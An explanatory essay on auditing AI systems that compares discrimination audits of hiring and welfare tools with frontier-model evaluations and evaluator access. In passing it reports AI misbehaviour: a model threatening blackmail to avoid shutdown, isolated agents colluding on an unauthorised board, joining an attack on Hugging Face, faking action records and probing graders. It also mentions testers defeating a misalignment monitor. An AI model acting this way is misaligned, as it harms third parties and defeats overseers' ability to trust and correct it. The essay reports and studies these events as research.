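A prediction based on a test can fail in two ways. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) distinguishes internal validity, whether a score accurately reflects the ability the testers wanted to measure, from external validity, whether that ability carries over to real use. AISI's test of Mythos Preview was weak on both, because AISI limited the model's tokens and simulated a network without defenders.

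*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a test can produce the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover. The survey also describes a review of 445 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models), of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed relied on isolated single-turn exchanges, even though people in safety-critical work use models over longer interactions.

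A test may also show that a behaviour is possible without showing how often to expect it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave several models access to an invented user's emails, which revealed an extramarital affair and a plan to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had closed off the model's other options so that blackmail looked like the best one left. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that they defended this as a way of finding real dangers. It also reports that AISI researchers complained that many tests of this kind lacked hypotheses and control conditions. AISI is now trying to separate what models can do from what they tend to do. Forecasting harm requires knowing both, as well as roughly how many people will use the model and for what.

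### The cost of waiting for data

Suppose again that an employer's software selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B. An auditor wants a statistical test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no gap, and that detects a gap of this size 80% of the time. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives the usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, which surgeons use to plan comparisons of treatments:

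n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80)]² / 0.10² ≈ 293

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%, the 0.25 is the average of the two selection rates, and the 0.10 is the gap between them. By the time 293 people from each group have applied, the software has selected about 59 from group B, about 29 fewer than the 88 or so it would have selected at group A's rate. If 50 people from each group apply every year, collecting the data takes almost six years, and one audit in five would still miss the gap.

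A smaller gap is less likely to harm any one applicant, but it harms more applicants before an auditor can be reasonably sure it exists. If the software selects 25% of group B instead of 20%, the auditor needs about 1,250 people in each group, and by then the software has passed over about 62 extra people.

An auditor who gets several years of old records can do the calculation on the first day, which helps future applicants but not those already rejected. Monthly checks can reveal a large gap sooner, but each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm unless the auditor corrects for it. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that you can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. If she is right, some people will always suffer discrimination before there is evidence of it.

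### What a clean test leaves open

Testing before release avoids that problem, but it is bad at finding rare failures. Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of it refusing all 1,000 would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. Across 10 million similar requests, the model could still fail as many as about 30,000 times. To lower the limit to one failure in 10 million, the developer would need about 30 million tests in a row without a failure, which is three times the number of requests.

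Even the 0.3% limit applies only if the test requests resemble real ones. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Testers can do better than counting failures by estimating how likely each test request is to produce the harmful behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these estimates to forecast when failures will start to appear among a much larger number of requests. It can extrapolate because the highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows. Its forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times the number of requests tested. Going from 1,000 tests to 10 million uses is a factor of 10,000, which is beyond that range. Extrapolation also can't help much with a type of request that the sample left out.

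### AI help for laboratory novices

Developers worry that their models could help untrained people make biological weapons, partly because the models do well on written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory.

They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, without being taught how to do them.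 The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did so in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%), so there was no sign of a benefit. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

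That range includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial boost. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

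It does show that a model's high test score was a poor guide to what these novices could do. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because experts write the test questions in technical terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

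Other studies have found similar gaps. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues cite a randomized trial by METR in which software developers, contrary to expectations, took longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models that had done well on benchmarks gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

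But developers have released much more capable models since the laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. A trial like theirs is also hard to fit in before a release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the non-profit SecureBio had four business days to assess the biology capabilities of OpenAI's Astra.

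### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Fairness tests can mislead too. Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which applications to investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, reports that the city followed nearly all the standard advice. It left gender, nationality and age out of the model, consulted outside experts and tested for bias.

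The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and learned from 3,400 past investigations. To judge fairness, the city chose to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged for investigation. Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model showing that it wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, the model was wrong in 33% of non-Dutch cases and 40% of Dutch cases. An auditor using this second measure would instead have reported a bias against Dutch applicants.

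Before the pilot, the city ran the model on recent applications, and experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model turned out to be biased against people with a migration background. The city's data scientists then reweighted the cases in its training data, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. On the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page, the city told the public that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

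In the spring and summer of 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and this time an investigation had real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction:

| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Gender more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, before the pilot | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
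| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city's own bias test could not have found this disparity because the city had never checked for it.

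The training data explains part of the failure. According to the city, more than half of the cases in it deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on those cases was likely to flag too many applicants, and the city could have raised the score at which it flagged someone. That doesn't explain why the bias changed direction, but chance may have contributed. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one man in ten, a gap of 22% would arise by chance about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged more people than that, chance is a less likely explanation.

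The pilot was also flawed as a measurement. The Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare the model only with how caseworkers had handled earlier applications.

The project team wanted about one more year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot instead. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The measured harm was a good reason to stop using the model, but nobody had shown that the old process was fairer.

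### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Frontier evaluators have also begun to study harm that has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations, which were meant to predict danger, led to a breach of Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards at the time.

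In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on how the models had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits for an OpenAI model that helped with the analysis. They worked from a dump of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

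They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how an automated scorer would grade their tasks, many of which were impossible to complete as instructed. They identified the attack as out of bounds but took part anyway. Together they achieved things that one agent probably could not have achieved alone, so a test of a single agent could have underestimated the danger. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, test scores had suggested more danger than the novices' results did.

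Wijk and colleagues checked their evidence in a way that auditors of hiring software could copy. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also published a long list of limitations:

- They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was not available to its own researchers either.
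- There was far too much text to read, so they relied on AI agents that made mistakes, some of which they did not notice for a while.
- Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes they found were small and obvious, but they may have missed better ones.
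- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though they say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study", and the investigators would probably agree, since the title describes it as brief.

The two sides agreed on seven questions for the investigation, mostly about what the agents did and why. They excluded the extent of the security compromise, the origin of the behaviour in training, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The study explains the conduct behind a real harm but doesn't measure the harm. An algorithmic-accountability auditor would have started by asking what Hugging Face and its users had lost. The investigation also covers only one incident, so it can't provide a rate for predicting the next one.

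### Irreversible and recurrent harms

At the extremes, it is right to say that people must predict irreversible harms and measure recurrent ones. Nobody should wait for an engineered epidemic to find out whether a model can help cause one. A hiring tool that screens thousands of people a year produces plenty of data, and the employer can change the tool once a gap between groups appears.

But a harm can be both recurrent and irreversible. From about 2013, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system, with the help of a risk-profiling algorithm. The accusations continued for six years, long enough to count the mistakes. They also put families into debt and pushed some into poverty, and later repayment cannot undo those years of hardship. A system like this needs testing before use and a count of its errors from the first month.

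Severe harms can also have smaller precursors that someone could count. OpenAI has disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody can know whether counting those boards would have led OpenAI to expect the attack, but the count would have been better evidence than a test in which each agent worked alone.

Predictions also need measurements to calibrate them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* argues that a safety score can't track real harm unless it is calibrated against what happens in the field. No such data exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the predictions that matter most are also the hardest to check. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about settings that weren't tested. He also thinks there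 is fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks for the sake of very long-term goals, so he doesn't regard testing as useless.

A hiring tool built on a general-purpose model needs both kinds of work. Before using it, the employer can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, which costs little and rejects no real applicant. The employer can then decide what impact ratio would make it stop, use the tool for a limited number of vacancies, and calculate the ratio. Amsterdam did something close to this and was able to end the experiment after a few months.

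A limited trial makes sense only if people can tolerate the first failures. If a city investigates an applicant by mistake, it can call off the investigation, though the applicant may already have waited weeks for money. Once a model has given someone instructions for a weapon, the developer can't take them back, so it has to decide beforehand based on a prediction, even if the prediction is poor.

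## Access: outcome data and model internals

An employer that tries a hiring tool on a few vacancies already has the results, but an outside auditor must ask for them. Deployment auditors mostly ask for records of what happened to people, while frontier evaluators ask for access to the model's internals and information about how the developer trained it.

### What each kind of auditor asks for

A deployment auditor needs the decisions the system contributed to and the demographic group of each person it assessed, because calculating an impact ratio requires both. To trace a gap between groups to a particular stage, the auditor also wants logs of the scores, the filters staff applied, and the occasions when staff overruled the software. Without such logs, Galdón-Clavell could not tell how many people the sex and age filters at Barcelona's employment agency had excluded.

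Complaints help an auditor decide what to measure. Complaints from parents, for instance, might have prompted Amsterdam to check how its welfare model treated them. Auditors also want to ask operators, the people who use the system, whether they follow or ignore its scores. Radiya-Dixit had to audit the police trials from public information alone.

Frontier evaluators ask for different evidence:

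| Evidence | What evaluators want it for |
|---|---|
| Weights, and activations (the numbers a model computes while it works) | To look for knowledge or aims that don't show in its answers |
| Reasoning traces | To see whether the model planned to cheat or recognised a test |
| Training records | To find out whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and when the behaviour began |
| Versions without safeguards | To measure what a thief, or a user who got past the safeguards, could do with the model |
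| Staff interviews | To learn what nobody wrote down, and whether staff follow the written policy |

Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in "scheming" (a model's covert pursuit of goals its developer didn't intend), wants outsiders to examine whole training runs, including saved versions of the model, its attempts at the training tasks, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. In September 2026, Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training in May supports this. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments, so it has a stake in the conclusion.

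### The argument against black-box audits

The best-known case for deep access comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access lets an auditor send a system inputs and read its outputs, and nothing more. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. Grey-box access is anything in between. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests. Its argument has roughly this form:

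1. A rigorous audit should find serious failures, including rare ones, and help people to explain and fix them.
2. An auditor who can only query a system sees a tiny part of its possible behaviour, and the choice of queries shapes the result.
3. White-box and outside-the-box access let auditors find and explain failures that queries miss.
4. Developers can give this access without much extra risk of leaks.
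5. So black-box access alone is insufficient for a rigorous audit, and developers should allow more when people need a rigorous one.

No finite number of queries can rule out a failure without further assumptions. Auditors also can't tell from queries whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it, which matters if someone could steal the model and run it without the filter. Developers who know the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because the reasons language models give often don't match how they reached the answer.

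White-box access gives the auditor better tools. An auditor attacking an image classifier can calculate its gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the result, instead of trying changes at random. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training only suppressed, because a small number of harmful examples can undo much of that training. Casper and colleagues also describe a test for sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor who reads a model's answers may find examples of it pandering to users' politics, but finding none doesn't rule pandering out. If nobody can tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that is better evidence that the model doesn't pander.

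Inspecting internals doesn't provide a guarantee either, and the paper concedes that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly. Later evidence supports access to training records more strongly than access to internals. Tools for inspecting internals did not give the best results in AuditBench, and Anthropic's blind auditing exercise could not separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. But METR's questions about how Anthropic had trained its model led the company to revise its sabotage risk report.

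The claim about leaks matters for whether developers will allow more than black-box access, though the case that black-box audits are insufficient doesn't depend on it. Casper and colleagues suggest three protections. A developer can let auditors run white-box tests remotely without copying the weights. It can have them work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. It can also bind them to confidentiality, as companies do with financial auditors. They add that employees may be a greater danger than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

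In October 2026, The Indian Express reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as a minimum, noting that querying gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, works on any kind of model, and lets an auditor try cases that haven't come up yet. This is compatible with Casper's argument, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. But the paper goes too far when it calls the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. They are faithful only if customers get the same version under the same settings, and if the model doesn't detect that it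 is being tested.

### The argument applied to a hiring tool

Casper and colleagues mention discrimination only in passing. Suppose a rejected applicant claims that an employer's screening tool turned away too many women. An auditor who could query the model and read all its weights still couldn't settle the claim, because the employer's impact ratio can't be calculated from these alone. Outside-the-box access would help only if it included the employer's own records.

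To test only whether a woman's name lowers the score, an auditor can use paired CVs, which require black-box access and no demographic data. The auditor could adapt the sycophancy test to check whether an applicant's sex can be worked out from the model's activations. With real CVs it nearly always could be, since career breaks, job titles and hobbies all give some indication of sex. The auditor would still have to find out whether the model used that information and how many women lost an interview as a result.

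Model internals and training records become more useful later in a Title VII case, when a claimant may try to show that another tool would select equally good staff with a smaller gap between groups. This may require retraining or adjusting the existing tool, which is difficult without the model and its data.

The more common obstacle is that the employer doesn't know which group people belong to. Suppose an employer selects 300 of 1,000 applicants and knows the sex of 760. It selected 120 of the 380 known men and 100 of the 380 known women, so the women's selection rate was 0.83 times the men's. The other 240 applicants, 80 of whom were selected, left the question blank, the same share as in Barcelona's records. If those 80 were all men and the remaining 160 were all women, the women's rate would be only 0.43 times the men's. If the 80 were all women and the 160 all men, the men's rate would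 be 0.57 times the women's. Neither extreme is likely, but they show how much the missing answers could change the result.

The law may also restrict the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and the people who consent may not be typical. An auditor can instead estimate race from names and addresses, but wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make a real gap look smaller. An auditor with access to the model's weights still faces all of these problems.

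Black-box access is therefore also insufficient for a full discrimination audit, which needs evidence about the people the system judged. Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access is strongest for failures that are rare, hidden, or likely to appear only after someone modifies the model.

### Access at the end of 2025

According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors seldom had such access, and the contracts that granted it were rarely public. Outsiders therefore often could not tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone had softened or withheld an unfavourable result. Brundage and colleagues judge that the best practice at the time reached only the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels.

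The better arrangements still centred on models close to release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveyed AI companies about their safety practices, that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. The testers included METR, Apollo, and the American and British AI safety institutes. An exception was METR's review, published that autumn, of Anthropic's sabotage report. The review drew on internal documents.

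Access went further in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The testing was part of a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's terms

On 12 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies bring in "embedded evaluators", outside assessors who work inside a developer for a period. Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training, talk to staff, and see how the company builds and deploys its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

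At the end of the month, Apollo Research published principles for this kind of work, calling for assessments to be claim-based and publicly reported. In a claim-based assessment, the developer makes a specific statement, such as that training did not reward a model for undermining its overseers, and the evaluator investigates whether it is true. This would make an embedded evaluation more like an accountant's assurance engagement, but an evaluator who checks only agreed claims may miss a problem that nobody made a claim about.

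Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, the kind of tie that a group of evaluators had opposed in an open letter.

METR got the deepest access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what was removed. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with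 METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

This is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

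Even with employee-level access, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. This is not full white-box access, because an auditor who doesn't know a model's architecture can't freely inspect its internals. The lack of customer data would matter more to a deployment auditor. If an employer used Claude to screen applicants, METR could learn a great deal about how Anthropic manages risk and still not see whom the employer had rejected.

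### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed its first agreements, with four organisations. It said the organisations would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needed. These included saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

| | What it assesses | What it can see | What it will publish |
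|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect this | Code, training data, rewards, reasoning traces and selected models, for agreed claims and periods | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records | Its findings |
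| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved models and safety documents | Its findings |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training, to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can remove confidential information from what all four evaluators publish. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Press coverage doesn't give the length of the other three assessments. METR will set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and has provisionally agreed with OpenAI on a second assessment, of the company's monitoring. But OpenAI acknowledged that the first assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones reports that METR had said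 evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Apollo published the most detail about its terms. It will investigate four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

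A separate rule limits what Apollo can publish from these conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning during training. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, though readers might not learn what information was missing.

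Critics said this was not what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessments were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She valued interviews because staff help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

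Tomek Korbak made a similar complaint, writing that OpenAI was quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, and the company later fired him and two other safety employees. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of partners but also thought the agreements fell short of the pledge.

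OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can use a set process to get official statements about things they learn informally.

The critics are right about the pledge. An employee can read internal messages and doesn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. The lack of a standard doesn't answer their criticism, because Altman had promised a level of access and Anthropic had given METR something much closer to it a month earlier. OpenAI can fairly say that reasoning traces, rewards and model versions from the middle of training go well beyond what most outsiders saw in 2025.

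Narrow work can also be productive. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned behaviour and had found several new weaknesses.

### Redaction and replication

Deep access often makes an audit harder for the public to check. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, in a project separate from the embedded evaluations. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training and computing power, reviewed results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

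Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR said the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. It also said it had seen no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. Outsiders therefore could not see why METR had made this forecast.

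Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a real safety argument as well as a commercial one, but outsiders cannot judge whether it justified each redaction.

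Buolamwini and Gebru couldn't see inside the programs they tested for Gender Shades, but others could repeat their test. Raji and Buolamwini were therefore able to check IBM's account of its own repairs. Nobody could check METR's figure this way without Anthropic's data. But a black-box test isn't always repeatable, since a company can change or withdraw the model.

How much a company redacts also depends on the subject, because details of how a model misbehaved are less useful to competitors than details of how to train a better one. METR said that, except where noted, the companies in its early 2026 pilot study had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, even though it had tested their unreleased models.

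Evaluators with confidential access can still criticize the company. In May, after Anthropic had given it non-public material, METR said publicly that the company's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly designed questions.

Deployment auditors face a similar trade-off because the records they need are personal. A New York employer can publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group, so anyone can check the arithmetic. But the employer can't publish the applicants' files, so readers must trust the auditor's counts.

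Some arrangements require less trust. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator, and publish a shorter version. Casper and colleagues describe a method in which auditors write their tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. The auditors could then publish the tests so other experts could criticise the method without seeing the model. A second team with the same access could also repeat the work confidentially, which would catch many honest mistakes. The public would still be relying on two teams that the company had given access.

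## Auditor independence

An auditor who relies on a company for access may also rely on it for money, for the questions to investigate, and for permission to publish. When people call an auditor "independent", they may mean any of these things:

1. The auditor works for a different organisation from the one that built or uses the system.
2. The auditor's income does not depend on the company or on the findings.
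3. The auditor decides what to investigate and how.
4. The auditor decides what to publish.
5. The company cannot retaliate over an unwelcome finding, for instance by suing, cancelling the next contract, or refusing access to its next model.

Algorithmic-accountability researchers emphasise the last three most, because they often work without the company's consent and sometimes receive legal threats for it. Frontier evaluators usually work under an agreement with the developer, so they have focused on its terms, such as who pays, who can edit the report, and which conflicts of interest the evaluator must disclose. Both communities care about organisational separation, but they require different degrees of it. Birhane and colleagues accept an in-house team that is separate from the builders, while Brundage and colleagues don't think a company's internal auditors are independent enough to reassure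 outsiders.

### Employees, contractors and uninvited outsiders

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual three types of audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone the customer hires examines it, as when a city checks facial recognition software before buying it. In a third-party audit, a supposedly independent body examines it, usually against a standard set in advance.

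Raji and colleagues also distinguish internal from external oversight. Oversight is internal if the company employs or contracts with the people who do it, and external otherwise. A consultancy hired by a software vendor therefore does internal oversight, even though it is a third party. If the vendor also sets the scope, controls access and can ignore the findings, Raji and colleagues think the audit may be no different in practice from one the vendor does itself.

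Academics, journalists and campaigners who investigate a product without the company's permission are external auditors. They are useful partly because a company with something to hide is unlikely to invite an auditor. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that company lawyers worry about losing "plausible deniability" if she finds a problem they can't fix. She called this the most common reason companies don't hire her. Voluntary audits will therefore tend to make an industry look better than it is.

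Companies can also overrule their own staff. Raji and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of researchers who had criticised large language models, and reports that Facebook suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Insiders also tend to focus on the concerns of regulators and customers. A company that sells policing software, for example, has more reason to consult police forces than the people they police.

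Uninvited auditors have worse access and take more legal risk than invited ones. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers ads. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society watchdogs. A researcher who can't afford a lawyer may drop a lawful study under legal pressure like this.

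### HireVue and pymetrics

Two audits of hiring software, both from 2020, were early attempts at something between an in-house check and an uninvited investigation.

HireVue sells software that scores job candidates on recorded interviews and psychometric games, and it hired O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, to audit it. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the audit covered one use of the software, a ready-made assessment for early-career candidates. The auditors read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher, and groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They did not examine HireVue's code or training data.

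One useful discovery from the interviews was that HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech, and that this rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm. This closed the gap in how often candidates were set aside, but it did not by itself show that the new scores were fair. ORCAA relied on HireVue's account of which fixes the company had made.

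ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue quoted this in its announcement, *Industry leadership*, and several publications accused the company of misrepresenting a narrow audit. HireVue replied that its press release had stated the scope and that ORCAA had asked to study a single use. The Markup quotes HireVue as calling that use representative, but ORCAA wrote that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. O'Neil said she could not comment on the audit. HireVue put the report on its website, though Raji and colleagues say that readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see it.

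The headline of Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) linked the change to the audit, but ORCAA recorded that HireVue had begun to phase out visual analysis before the audit started.

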